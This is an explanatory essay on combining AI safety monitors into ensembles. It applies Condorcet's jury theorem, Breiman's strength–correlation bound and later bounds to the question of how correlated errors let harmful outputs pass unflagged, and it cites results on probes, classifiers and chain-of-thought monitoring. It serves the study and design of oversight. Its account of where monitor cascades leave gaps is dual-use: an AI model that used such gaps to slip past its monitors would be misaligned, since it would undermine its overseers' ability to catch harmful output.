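# Breiman's strength–correlation bound and ensembles of AI safety monitors

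## Why several monitors are used, and what independence would buy

Companies that run large language models use monitors as well as training to guard against harmful output. A monitor is a classifier, a probe or a second language model used as a judge, which reads a model's output and either flags it or lets it pass. The company can block flagged output, replace it with something safer or send it to a person for review. Many developers run several monitors on the same traffic and combine their verdicts or scores into one decision. Monitors combined in this way are called an ensemble.

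An ensemble uses several monitors so that one can catch what another misses. This helps less when the monitors often make mistakes on the same outputs. Statisticians had already studied this problem before language models existed. In 2001, Leo Breiman proved an upper bound on a voting ensemble's error that depends only on the average strength of its members and the average correlation between them.

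### What monitors read, and how they err

A text monitor is a language model that reads the monitored model's inputs and outputs. An activation monitor, or probe, is a much smaller classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while generating text. Because the model already computes these numbers, a probe needs little extra computation and can score every token (a word or piece of a word) as it appears. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* and build an activation monitor.

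Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read this chain of thought too. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, define a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads the reasoning, along with other relevant information, and flags suspicious interactions. They recommend the method but acknowledge that it misses some misbehaviour. Its value also varies between models. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning than earlier models. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, treat this as a warning and want developers to publish separate results for monitors that read only the actions, only the reasoning, or everything.

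A monitor can miss a harmful output or raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless one. The miss rate is the share of harmful outputs that the monitor lets pass. Most monitors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold for flagging, so the operator can usually reduce misses by accepting more false alarms.

Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI trained a probe to detect help with cyberattacks and compared it with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that scored the same material under a written policy. With thresholds set so that each monitor flagged at most 5% of benign sessions in a validation set, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test data and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%, so their miss rates were 6.9% and 27.3%. The comparison may favour the probe, because the same automated procedure labelled both its training data and the test data. On isolated requests,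 which differ from the long agent sessions the probe was trained on, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates. Loosening the probe's threshold on these requests raised its catch rate from 67.6% to 78.7% and its false-alarm rate from 2.0% to 5.7%.

False alarms matter too, because one flag can interrupt a legitimate session and a popular service handles a great many such sessions. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries for the company's newer safeguard, 87% lower than the original version's.

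That safeguard also illustrates the two usual reasons for running more than one monitor. The first is to save compute. A a small probe screens all traffic and passes only the suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the total, to a larger text classifier. The second is that the two monitors catch different things. On a collection of jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. OpenAI uses more stages. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by human responders.

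### Three ways to combine verdicts

Suppose three monitors read the same message and two of them flag it. The ensemble flags the message under the majority rule, and also under the any-flag rule, which requires only one flag. The message passes under the all-flag rule because one monitor did not flag it.

The choice of rule matters a lot. Suppose each of the three monitors misses 10% of harmful outputs and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless ones, and assume for now that their errors are independent.

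| Rule | Harmful outputs missed | Harmless outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 10% | 5% |
| Any-flag | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Majority | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All-flag | 27.1% | 0.01% |

Under the any-flag rule, a harmful output escapes only if all three monitors miss it. If each monitor independently misses 10% of harmful outputs, this happens to one in a thousand of them (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). However, a false alarm from any monitor becomes a false alarm for the ensemble. The all-flag rule reduces false alarms but lets a harmful output through if even one monitor misses it. Only the majority rule produces both fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single monitor.

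Working systems are often less tidy than this. In the production system of Cunningham and colleagues, an exchange that the probe flags is scored by a weighted average of the probe's score and the classifier's. Exchanges that the probe does not flag never reach the classifier, so no later stage can catch what the probe misses. The designers can set a low threshold for the probe because a flag leads to a check by the classifier rather than a refusal.

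### Condorcet's theorem

The majority row of the table is a small instance of a 1785 theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern statement, which concerns a group voting between two options, one of them correct. If each voter has the same probability p of being right, p is greater than one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently, then the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and converges to one. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of eleven and about 98% in a group of 101.

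The convergence follows from the law of large numbers. As the group grows, the share of correct votes settles near p, which is above one half. The steady increase follows from what happens when two voters join a group of odd size. They can change the result only if the majority led by one vote and both newcomers vote against it. They therefore correct a wrong majority when both are right and overturn a correct one when both are wrong. The odds of a correction against a new error are p to 1 − p, so adding voters helps whenever p is above one half. When p is below one half, adding voters hurts, and the best jury is a single voter.

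The independence premise tends to fail even when voters are kept apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to common causes. Jurors who never speak to each other have still heard the same witness, and if she misled one of them, she probably misled the rest. One reply is to hold the shared evidence fixed and assume independence only within a given case. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, explain why this does not restore Condorcet's conclusion. In some cases, the evidence is so misleading that each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, and a larger jury then does worse. If cases that favour the truth are common enough, larger groups are still more reliable on average, but their reliability levels off short of certainty.

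In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, with harm following only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, that happens once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, it happens 10% of the time, and nine of the ten safeguards add nothing. A single safeguard with a 1% failure rate would then be ten times safer than all ten together. Dung and Mai also analyzed seven techniques for making models safe by training or design, and found that many of them share failure modes. That analysis is theoretical and does not cover monitors.

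### Two monitors with correlated misses

Real ensembles fall between Dung and Mai's two extremes, so describing them requires a measure of how much the monitors' errors overlap. If monitors A and B read the same 1,000 harmful outputs, we can count how many both catch, only A catches, only B catches, and both miss.

| | B misses | B catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 37 | 63 | 100 |
| A catches | 63 | 837 | 900 |
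| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Each monitor has a miss rate of 10%. If their misses were independent, B would miss about 10 of the 100 outputs that A misses, but the top left cell shows that it misses 37. The error correlation, ρ, measures this excess. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the two monitors err on exactly the same outputs.

The formula takes a few lines, and Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, derive it for a closely related case, two models that both accept the same false claim. Let E₁ equal 1 when monitor A misses an output and 0 when it catches it, and let E₂ do the same for B. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the miss rates p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ equals 1 only when both monitors miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The covariance of the two indicators is therefore P(both miss) − p₁p₂. An indicator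 with average p has variance p(1 − p), and a correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations:

ρ = [P(both miss) − p₁p₂] / √(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

Solving for the joint miss rate gives

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the joint miss rate that independent monitors would have, and the second is what correlation adds. For the two monitors in the table, with 10% miss rates and ρ = 0.3, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037, or 3.7%, against 1% under independence. The value 0.3 is illustrative, but it is not far from the average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured between pairs of models.

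If monitors A and B each miss 10% of harmful outputs and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, B misses 37% of the outputs that A misses. At the same correlation, multiplying the miss rates gives a larger proportional error as the monitors improve. Two monitors with 1% miss rates and the same ρ both miss 0.31% of harmful outputs, about 30 times the 0.01% that independence predicts.

The less correlated partner is not always the better choice. Gorbett and colleagues warn that a more diverse overseer may also have a higher error rate, and under the formula that can outweigh the benefit of lower correlation. Replacing B with a monitor whose correlation with A is only 0.1 but which misses 25% of harmful outputs gives a joint miss rate of 3.8%, slightly worse than before.

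The correlation used in the formula has to come from harmful outputs alone, because an error is a miss only when the output is harmful. A correlation computed over both harmful and harmless outputs also reflects shared false alarms, and it can differ a lot from the correlation that matters for joint misses.

### What the miss rates alone can tell

Often nobody has measured ρ, and the two miss rates are all there is to go on. They still confine the joint miss rate to a range, known as the Fréchet bounds:

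max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The upper limit holds because the monitors cannot share more misses than the better one makes. The lower limit is zero unless the miss rates add up to more than 100%, in which case some misses must overlap. Any pair of monitors worth deploying will have a lower limit of zero, so the miss rates alone cannot rule out that each monitor catches everything the other misses.

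Gorbett and colleagues note that two monitors with miss rates of 10% and 5% have a joint miss rate of 0.5% if they are independent, but that the joint rate can be as high as 5%, ten times as much, with no change in either monitor's accuracy. The limits on the joint rate also restrict ρ, which can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. At 10% and 5% its maximum is about 0.69, so a measured correlation of 0.6 looks moderate but would be close to total overlap.

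Reflection AI's two monitors, a probe and Kimi K3, have miss rates of 6.9% and 27.3%. Their joint miss rate would be 1.9% if the misses were independent, but the individual rates alone allow anything from zero to 6.9%. At 6.9%, Kimi K3 would catch nothing that the probe missed, so under an any-flag rule it would add only false alarms.

With more than two monitors, the correlations between pairs no longer determine what share of harmful outputs every monitor misses, or how much each further monitor adds. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of harmful outputs, and each pair has 3.7% that both miss. The share that all three miss could be zero, or it could be the full 3.7%, in which case the third monitor catches nothing that the other two both missed.

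## How Breiman derived the bound

The correlations between pairs of monitors limit how often the majority can be wrong, though they do not determine how often a whole panel misses the same output. Breiman (2001) proved the limit on majority error for ensembles of decision trees in *Random Forests*. A decision tree classifies an item through a series of tests, such as whether a measurement exceeds a certain value. A random forest contains many trees, which differ because of two random steps in their training. Each tree is trained on its own random sample of the training examples, with some examples repeated and about a third left out. Each test in a tree must also use measurements from a small, randomly selected set. The forest then assigns the item to the class that receives the most votes from its trees.

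Breiman took much of this from Amit and Geman's *Shape Quantization and Recognition with Randomized Trees* (1997), a paper on recognising handwritten digits and distorted printed symbols. There were too many possible questions about an image to search them all, so each tree picked the best of a small random sample at every step. On a set of 293 symbols, the average tree was right 27% of the time, and 100 trees combined were right 96% of the time.

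Amit and Geman also derived an upper bound on the error for each class. It grows with the average covariance between trees and shrinks as the average estimate moves away from the point where another class would win. For the ten classes they tried, the bound ranged from 2% to 32%. Breiman called his analysis a "simplified and extended version" of theirs. His bound covers all classes at once and depends on only two numbers, strength and correlation.

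### Margin and strength

Breiman wrote about trees, but the proof of the bound works for any population of classifiers from which members are drawn at random, so the members can be monitors. Zhu (2007), in *Kernels and Ensembles*, stresses that the theorem does not specify the random mechanism.

An output's margin m is the share of the monitor population that votes for the right class minus the share that votes for the most popular wrong class. Suppose monitors sort outputs into harmless, fraud and cyber misuse. If 50% choose the right class for an output and the other two classes get 30% and 20%, the margin is 0.2. A large ensemble is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. The strength s is the average margin over all outputs.

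The raw margin r of one member's vote is 1 if the member picks the right class, −1 if it picks the most popular wrong class and 0 if it picks any other wrong class. Averaging r over the population gives m, here 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0 = 0.2.

A two-class example will help with the proof. Of 1,000 outputs, 900 are ordinary, and 90% of monitors judge each of them correctly. The other 100 are hard, and only 40% of monitors judge each of them correctly. The margins are 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on ordinary outputs and 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on hard ones, so the strength is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.7. The average monitor errs on 15% of outputs. A very large ensemble errs on 10%, which are all the hard outputs and no others.

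### The proof

The ensemble's error is the probability that m is negative. Since m averages s, a negative m lies more than s below its average. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often that can happen: a quantity with variance V differs from its average by d or more with probability at most V/d². Setting d equal to s gives

error ≤ var(m)/s²

This step works only if s is greater than zero, because otherwise a negative margin would not have to be far from the average. In the example, m is 0.1 above its average on 90% of outputs and 0.9 below it on the other 10%. Its variance is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, so the ceiling is 0.09/0.49, or 18.4%, compared with a true error of 10%.

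The next step expresses the variance through pairs of members. Draw two members, A and B, independently from the population. For any given output, the average of r over possible draws of A is m, and the same holds for B. Because the draws are independent, the average of the product r_A × r_B is m². Averaging this over all outputs and subtracting s² gives

var(m) = average over A and B of cov(r_A, r_B)

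So the variance of the margin is the average covariance between two independently drawn members. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Breiman defines ρ as the average correlation over pairs, with more weight on pairs whose raw margins vary more. With that definition,

var(m) = ρ × (average standard deviation)²

If all members have the same standard deviation, ρ is the ordinary average of the correlations. ρ cannot be negative because variances are never negative.

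The remaining step is to show that the squared average standard deviation is at most 1 − s². Breiman's line for this step, numbered (8), is hard to follow because it appears to square an average where the argument needs the average of a square. An online course chapter, also titled *Random Forests* like Breiman's paper, fills in the steps using Jensen's inequality, which implies that the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares.

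1. By Jensen's inequality, the squared average standard deviation is at most the average variance.
2. One member's variance is the average of r² over outputs minus the square of its average r. Since r is −1, 0 or 1, the average of r² is at most 1.
3. By Jensen's inequality again, the squares of the members' average raw margins have an average of at least s².
4. The average variance is therefore at most 1 − s².

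This gives var(m) ≤ ρ(1 − s²), and putting that into Chebyshev's inequality completes the proof:

error ≤ ρ(1 − s²)/s²

If all monitors in the example are equally accurate, ρ is 0.09/0.51, or about 0.18, and the formula again gives 18.4%. With two classes and equally accurate members, every step after Chebyshev's inequality is an equality, so the entire gap between 18.4% and 10% comes from that inequality.

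### The two-class form

The definitions are simpler for a monitor that only flags or passes, because there are just two classes. The margin is twice the share of correct votes minus one, and the strength is twice the average accuracy minus one. The requirement that strength be positive therefore means that average accuracy must be above 50%. A member's raw margin is 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, so ρ is the error correlation defined earlier for two monitors.

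In the example, two independently drawn monitors both err on 1% of ordinary outputs and 36% of hard ones, which is 4.5% of all outputs. Each monitor errs on 15% of outputs, so the earlier formula for the error correlation again gives 0.18.

Breiman adds that if the classes are coded as +1 and −1, ρ is the correlation between two members' votes, but this does not hold in general. Suppose two monitors are each right 90% of the time on both harmful and harmless outputs, with equal numbers of each and independent errors. Their error correlation is zero, but their votes have a correlation of 0.64 because both usually give the right answer. The two correlations are equal when all the outputs belong to one class. If all are harmful, for instance, every vote to pass an output is an error. When both classes are present, frequent agreement between monitors may only show that they are accurate.

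With three or more classes, the most popular wrong class depends on how the whole population votes, so strength is no longer a property of the individual members alone. Breiman offered an alternative that compares the right class with each wrong class separately and adds up the resulting bounds, but he did not estimate its terms in his experiments.

### What has to be independent

The proof uses independence only once, in drawing A and B separately from the same population. Unlike Condorcet's theorem, it does not assume that A and B make independent errors.

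All the trees in a forest learn from samples of the same training set. If that set contains no examples of some kind of item, most of the trees may misjudge items of that kind. The theorem still holds, but the shared weakness increases ρ. The same applies to monitors trained on the same collection of jailbreaks.

Independently drawn members can have correlated errors because outputs differ in difficulty. On any one output, the members err independently. In the example, A and B each have a 60% chance of misjudging a hard output, whether or not the other does. But if we know only that A has erred, the output is more likely than average to be hard, so the chance that B errs rises from 15% to 30%.

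The chapter *Random Forests* in the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* also uses ρ for a correlation between trees, which is easily confused with Breiman's. That ρ measures how far two trees' predictions for a single item would move together if new training data were collected repeatedly. Breiman's ρ measures how the errors of already trained trees coincide across items. Someone who tests finished monitors on a set of labelled outputs is estimating Breiman's ρ.

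Strength and correlation must also be measured on the kind of outputs the ensemble will screen, since both can vary with the kind of output. The theorem covers only majority voting, so it doesn't bound the error of an any-flag or all-flag rule.

### From a large population to a fixed panel

Breiman's proof treats the whole population of trees as voting. A companion theorem connects this to forests of finite size. As a forest grows, the share of its trees voting for each class approaches that class's share in the population, by the law of large numbers, so the forest's error converges to the probability that m is negative. Breiman concluded that adding trees does not make a forest overfit, that is, fit accidents of the training data ever more closely. *The Elements of Statistical Learning* agrees that adding trees does not cause overfitting, but notes that the limit itself can overfit the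 data.

Adding members can increase an ensemble's error, even though the error converges as the ensemble grows. In the example, a majority of three randomly drawn monitors errs on 9.0% of outputs on average, while a very large ensemble errs on 10%. The larger ensemble errs more often because it almost always misjudges hard outputs, though it almost never misjudges ordinary ones.

An operator usually has a few particular monitors and no population to draw from. The theorem covers this case too, if the K monitors on the panel are treated as the whole population and each draw picks one of them with equal probability. The margin is then the panel's actual margin, and the companion theorem is not needed. Since A and B are drawn independently, they can turn out to be the same monitor. This happens with probability 1/K, and a monitor's correlation with itself is 1. If the monitors are equally accurate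 and different monitors have an average error correlation of ρ, the correlation that enters the bound is

1/K + ρ(K − 1)/K = ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

*The Elements of Statistical Learning* gives the variance of an average of equally correlated quantities as the same expression multiplied by the variance of a single quantity. As the panel grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving only the first.

| Monitors on the panel | Value in the bound if ρ = 0 | Value in the bound if ρ = 0.3 |
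|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

Leaving out the second term would lead to false guarantees. For example, three monitors that each err independently on 10% of outputs have a ρ of zero, so the bound on their majority's error rate would be zero, but the majority errs on 2.8% of outputs.

On a fixed panel, different monitors can even have negatively correlated errors. Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, describe an ideal case in which no two members err on the same item. Suppose three monitors each err on a different third of the outputs. On each output, two monitors are right, so the majority never errs. The correlation between any two monitors is −0.5. The corrected value is therefore −0.5 + 1.5/3 = 0, and Breiman's bound correctly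 gives zero.

Panels with an even number of monitors can tie. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues count a tie as an error in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015). Breiman does not, but the bound holds either way because Chebyshev's inequality also covers a margin of exactly zero.

Germain and colleagues also allow members to have different weights and to give scores between −1 and 1 instead of votes. When there are two classes, Breiman's proof extends to both changes. For unequal weights, each draw picks a member with probability equal to its weight. For scores, r becomes the score multiplied by the correct label, and its square is still at most 1. The bound can therefore cover a weighted average of a probe's score and a classifier's, like the one in Anthropic's production system, if both monitors score every exchange and the scores are scaled so that the ensemble flags an output when the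 average is above zero.

### A related bound from joint errors

Masegosa and colleagues use the same idea of drawing two members to get a bound that does not mention correlation at all. If the majority is wrong about an output, at least half of the members are wrong about it. Let Z be the share of members that err, so that Z² is at least one quarter whenever the majority is wrong. The probability of that is at most four times the average of Z² (by Markov's inequality), and the average of Z² is the chance that two independently drawn members both err. Hence

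error ≤ 4 × P(both err)

In the example, the joint-error bound is 4 × 4.5%, or 18%, slightly below Breiman's 18.4%. Breiman's bound is tighter when a large ensemble has independent errors, because it falls to zero while the joint-error bound stays at four times the square of the average error rate.

The joint-error form has the advantage that how often two members both err can be estimated directly from a sample of labelled outputs. Breiman's theorem relates the true error to the true strength and correlation, and doesn't allow for errors in estimating strength and correlation. Masegosa and colleagues add such an allowance to their bound, and the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) presents the same result. If the members have equal weights, fixed in advance, and the joint error rate in the sample is 4.5%, the upper bound on the ensemble's error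 rate at 95% confidence is about 31% with 1,000 labelled outputs and 22% with 10,000.

### Averaging numbers instead of votes

Some ensembles predict a number, such as a price or a risk score, and average their members' predictions. For these, Breiman proved a simpler result. Let the error be the average squared difference between the prediction and the true value. If every tree's predictions have the right average over all items, then

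forest error ≤ ρ × average tree error

Here ρ is the weighted average correlation between two trees' residuals, where a residual is the true value minus the tree's prediction. The forest's residual is the average of its trees' residuals, so its average square equals the average product of the residuals of two independently drawn trees. Because each tree's residuals average zero, this average product is an average covariance. It equals ρ times the square of the residuals' average standard deviation, which by Jensen's inequality is at most ρ times the average tree error.

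This proof does not use Chebyshev's inequality, and strength does not appear in the result. The bound is loose only when the trees' standard deviations differ. On a data set of Boston house prices, Breiman estimated an average tree error of 26.3 and a correlation of 0.45. Their product is 11.8, and he estimated the forest's error at 11.6. Because his method derives the correlation from the forest's error, this close match does not independently test the theorem.

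The condition on averages matters for monitors that produce risk scores, because if every monitor rates outputs ten points safer than they are, the average of their scores will be off by the same ten points.

### Strength and correlation in Breiman's experiments

Making members stronger and less correlated lowers the bound, but a change that helps with one can hurt the other. When more measurements are available for each question in a tree, the questions tend to be better, but they also tend to be the same as those in the other trees.

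Breiman tested this on 208 sonar readings, each with 60 measurements. He varied the number of measurements available at each question from 1 to 50 and grew 100 trees at every setting. He repeated the whole procedure 80 times, each time holding back a different random tenth of the readings as a test set, which came to 400,000 trees in all. To estimate strength and correlation, he let the trees vote only on training examples that their own samples had left out. (Anyone who repeats the calculation should know that his appendix has a plus sign in the formula for the standard deviation where the algebra requires a minus.)

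Strength stopped rising at about four measurements per question, but correlation kept rising. The error fell slightly at first, was lowest at somewhere between four and eight measurements, and then rose gradually as additional measurements made the trees more alike without making them stronger.

The best setting differed for other data. On breast cancer data, strength barely changed while correlation rose slowly, so error was lowest with a single randomly constructed feature per question. On a larger set of satellite images, strength and correlation both rose slightly, and error fell slightly. Breiman conjectured that strength keeps improving for longer when the data set is larger and more complex.

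Breiman recommended the ratio ρ/s² as a guide to trade-offs between strength and correlation, where lower is better. To illustrate, he simulated a problem with ten classes and 1,000 weakly informative measurements, and grew forests of 2,000 to 2,500 trees at three settings.

| Measurements per question | Average tree error | Strength | Correlation | ρ/s² | Forest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
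| 1 | 80% | 0.069 | 0.012 | 2.5 | 10.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.22 | 0.045 | 0.91 | 3.0% |
| 25 | 60% | 0.28 | 0.065 | 0.83 | 2.8% |

Correlation rose more than fivefold from the first setting to the last, but strength rose fourfold. Because the ratio divides correlation by the square of strength, it fell by two thirds. The ratio ranked the three forests correctly by error, but the upper bound on error for the best forest was about 76%, while its measured error was 2.8%. The first forest was still improving when Breiman stopped adding trees, so its measured error of 10.7% somewhat overstates the error it would have reached with more trees.

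## How tight the bound is, and when it promises an improvement

The best of Breiman's simulated ten-class forests, grown with 25 measurements per question, had an error of 2.8% and a bound of about 76%. With 10 measurements, the error was 3.0% and the bound about 88%. With a single measurement, the formula gives a bound of about 250%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

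With 10 or 25 measurements, voting cut the error more than twentyfold, but the bound was higher than the average tree's error. Someone who knew only the strength and the correlation could not have known that voting would help.

### Where the slack comes from

Part of the gap arises because the proof replaces a member's variance with 1 − s², which assumes that every wrong vote goes to the most popular wrong class. With ten classes, many wrong votes go to other classes and have a raw margin of 0 instead of −1. In the forest with 10 measurements, the average tree was right on 35% of items. Since the strength was 0.22, the average tree must have picked the most popular wrong class on about 13%. The average of r² was about 0.48 rather than 1, and using 0.48 in the proof lowers the bound from 88% to about 40%.

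The rest comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which has to hold for every distribution of margins. In the same forest, the standard deviation of the margin was at most about 0.14, so a margin of zero was about 1.6 standard deviations below the average. Chebyshev's inequality allows up to 40% of items to lie that far from the average. If the margins followed a bell curve, about 6% would lie that far below the average, which is much closer to the measured 3.0%.

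Breiman thought the bound was probably loose and valued it as a guide to what makes a forest accurate. Later experiments support that use. In *A Study of Strength and Correlation in Random Forests*, Bernard, Heutte and Adam (2010) found that error tended to fall when strength rose and correlation fell at the same time, and that this held for forests of different sizes.

Germain and colleagues ran a similar check on AdaBoost, a method that adds classifiers one at a time and trains each new one with more weight on the items that earlier ones got wrong. They compared the ensemble's error with the members' average error, how often members disagreed, and the variance of the margin. None of these tracked the ensemble's error closely, but the C-bound, which combines them and is described below, rose and fell almost in line with it.

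### When the bound falls below the average member's error

With two classes, the average member errs on (1 − s)/2 of outputs. Breiman's bound guarantees that the majority does better than this only if

ρ(1 − s²)/s² < (1 − s)/2

Since 1 − s² equals (1 − s)(1 + s), the factor 1 − s cancels, which leaves

ρ < s²/(2(1 + s))

| Average accuracy | Strength | ρ must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
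| 70% | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.24 |

However accurate the members are, the threshold never exceeds 0.25. Above it, the bound cannot promise that voting helps.

For a fixed panel, the ρ in this condition includes the correction for drawing the same monitor twice. Four monitors with uncorrelated errors have a corrected ρ of 0.25, so the bound cannot guarantee an improvement however accurate they are. With five such monitors, it guarantees one only if each is more than 93% accurate. This is a weakness of the bound, since small panels of independent monitors do very well. If three independent monitors each err on 10% of outputs, their majority vote errs on 2.8%, but the bound on its error rate is 18.8%.

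The bound also doesn't guarantee an improvement in the earlier example of 900 ordinary and 100 hard outputs, because ρ is 0.18 and would have to be below 0.14. Voting still lowers the error rate there, from 15% for the average monitor to 10% for a very large ensemble.

Correlations between real model judges are well above the threshold. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models judge the same items and measured how their errors correlated. On RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers, the average error correlation was 0.44 and the best judge was right 95.5% of the time. Even if all nine judges were as accurate as the best one, the corrected correlation would be 0.50 and Breiman's bound would be about 10%, more than twice the best judge's 4.5% error. The panel's actual error was 7.3%.

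On AlphaNLI, where a judge picks the more plausible of two hypotheses, the correlation was 0.328 and the best judge was right 91.2% of the time. The same assumption gives a bound of about 19%, while the panel erred on 11.3% of items. The corrected correlation would have to be under 0.22 on RewardBench and under 0.19 on AlphaNLI for the bound to drop below a single judge's error. The other judges were weaker than the best one, so the true bounds are higher than the ones calculated here.

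### Sharper bounds from the same information

Chebyshev's inequality counts margins that lie far from the average in either direction, but a margin far above the average means that the ensemble was comfortably right. A one-sided argument avoids this waste. Let V be the variance of the margin m, and choose any number u that is zero or more. Whenever m is zero or negative, (u + s − m)² is at least (u + s)². The average of (u + s − m)² over all outputs is V + u². By Markov's inequality,

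error ≤ (V + u²)/(u + s)²

Setting u to zero gives V/s², which is the inequality that Breiman started from. Setting u to 1 − s gives, for two classes, the joint-error bound of Masegosa and colleagues, which is four times the chance that two independently drawn members both err. (They call that chance the expected tandem loss.) The lowest value comes from setting u to V/s:

error ≤ V/(V + s²)

This is the C-bound, which Lacasse and colleagues introduced in 2006. Because it uses the best possible u, it is never higher than Breiman's bound or the joint-error bound, and it never exceeds 100%. For Breiman's ten-class forests, it lowers the 88% to 47% and the 76% to 43%. *When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes Breiman's formula as a weaker but more intuitive relative of the C-bound.

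For two classes, Germain and colleagues also write the C-bound in terms of the members' average error e and their disagreement d, the share of outputs on which two independently drawn members vote differently:

error ≤ 1 − (1 − 2e)²/(1 − 2d)

For a given average error e, more disagreement d lowers the bound. An operator can estimate d from ordinary, unlabelled traffic, but needs labelled outputs to estimate e.

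An older bound does not depend on correlation. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the members are wrong, so the majority errs at most twice as often as the average member. This bound can be far too high. Germain and colleagues give the extreme case in which slightly fewer than half of the members err on every output. The majority is then always right, but the bound is almost 100%.

The table compares the four bounds for a large population of monitors that err on 10% of outputs with a ρ of 0.3. It also compares them for Kohli's two panels, again treating every judge as equal to the best.

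| | 10% error, ρ = 0.3 | RewardBench | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the average error | 20.0% | 9.0% | 17.6% |
| Breiman's bound | 16.9% | 10.4% | 19.0% |
| Joint-error bound | 14.8% | 9.4% | 16.0% |
| C-bound | 14.4% | 9.4% | 16.0% |
| Single member's error (assumed) | 10.0% | 4.5% | 8.8% |
| Panel's measured error | | 7.3% | 11.3% |

Every bound in the table is higher than the error of a single member. On RewardBench, the lowest bound is also the crudest, twice the average error. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote*, state that this happens when two members disagree less often than the average member errs. Otherwise, the C-bound is the lowest, followed by the joint-error bound and then twice the average error. For equally accurate members, twice the average error becomes the lowest when ρ exceeds s/(1 + s), which is 0.44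 at 90% accuracy.

Kohli's results on MNLI, a test with three possible answers, require no generous assumption because each judge's error rate is known. The judges erred on 32% of items on average, with an error correlation of 0.391. The C-bound limits the panel's error to about 77%, and the bound of twice the average error limits it to 65%. The panel erred on 28% of items.

Germain and colleagues proved that when members disagree at least as often as they err, some distribution of margins reaches the C-bound exactly, so no tighter bound can follow from average accuracy and disagreement alone. Replacing Breiman's bound with the C-bound changes the condition for a guaranteed improvement to ρ < s²/(1 + s)². At 90% accuracy, this raises the threshold only from 0.18 to 0.20, and the threshold still never exceeds 0.25 at any accuracy.

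### Bounds estimated from data

These comparisons assume that the members' error rates and correlations are known exactly. Masegosa and colleagues tested the bounds on 16 data sets, using random forests of 100 trees and allowing for sampling error. Twice the average error gave the lowest bound in most cases, and the joint-error bound was lowest on five data sets. The C-bound did poorly because it divides by estimated quantities, so uncertainty in them can raise it a lot.

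A low bound can still be a bad guide to building an ensemble. Masegosa and colleagues also chose the trees' weights to minimise either twice the average error or the joint-error bound. They left the C-bound out of this test because it is hard to minimise. Minimising twice the average error put nearly all the weight on a few of the best trees, and the forest's error on new data rose on every data set. Minimising the joint-error bound spread the weight over many trees and typically did not raise the error. A designer who weights monitors only by their individual accuracy risks the same mistake, because that method gives no extra weight to a monitor that catches what the others miss.

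### Stronger guarantees from an extra condition

Theisen and colleagues get past the 0.25 limit by ruling out some distributions of votes. They call an ensemble competent if narrow correct majorities are at least as common as narrow wrong ones. More exactly, among outputs where the majority's lead is no larger than any given size, correct majorities must be at least as common as wrong majorities and ties combined.

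With two classes, a competent ensemble never errs more often than its average member. Competence lets us match each output that the majority gets wrong with a different output that it gets right by an equal or smaller lead. If 60% of members err on the first output, at least 40% err on the second. The majority makes one error on the pair, and members average at least one.

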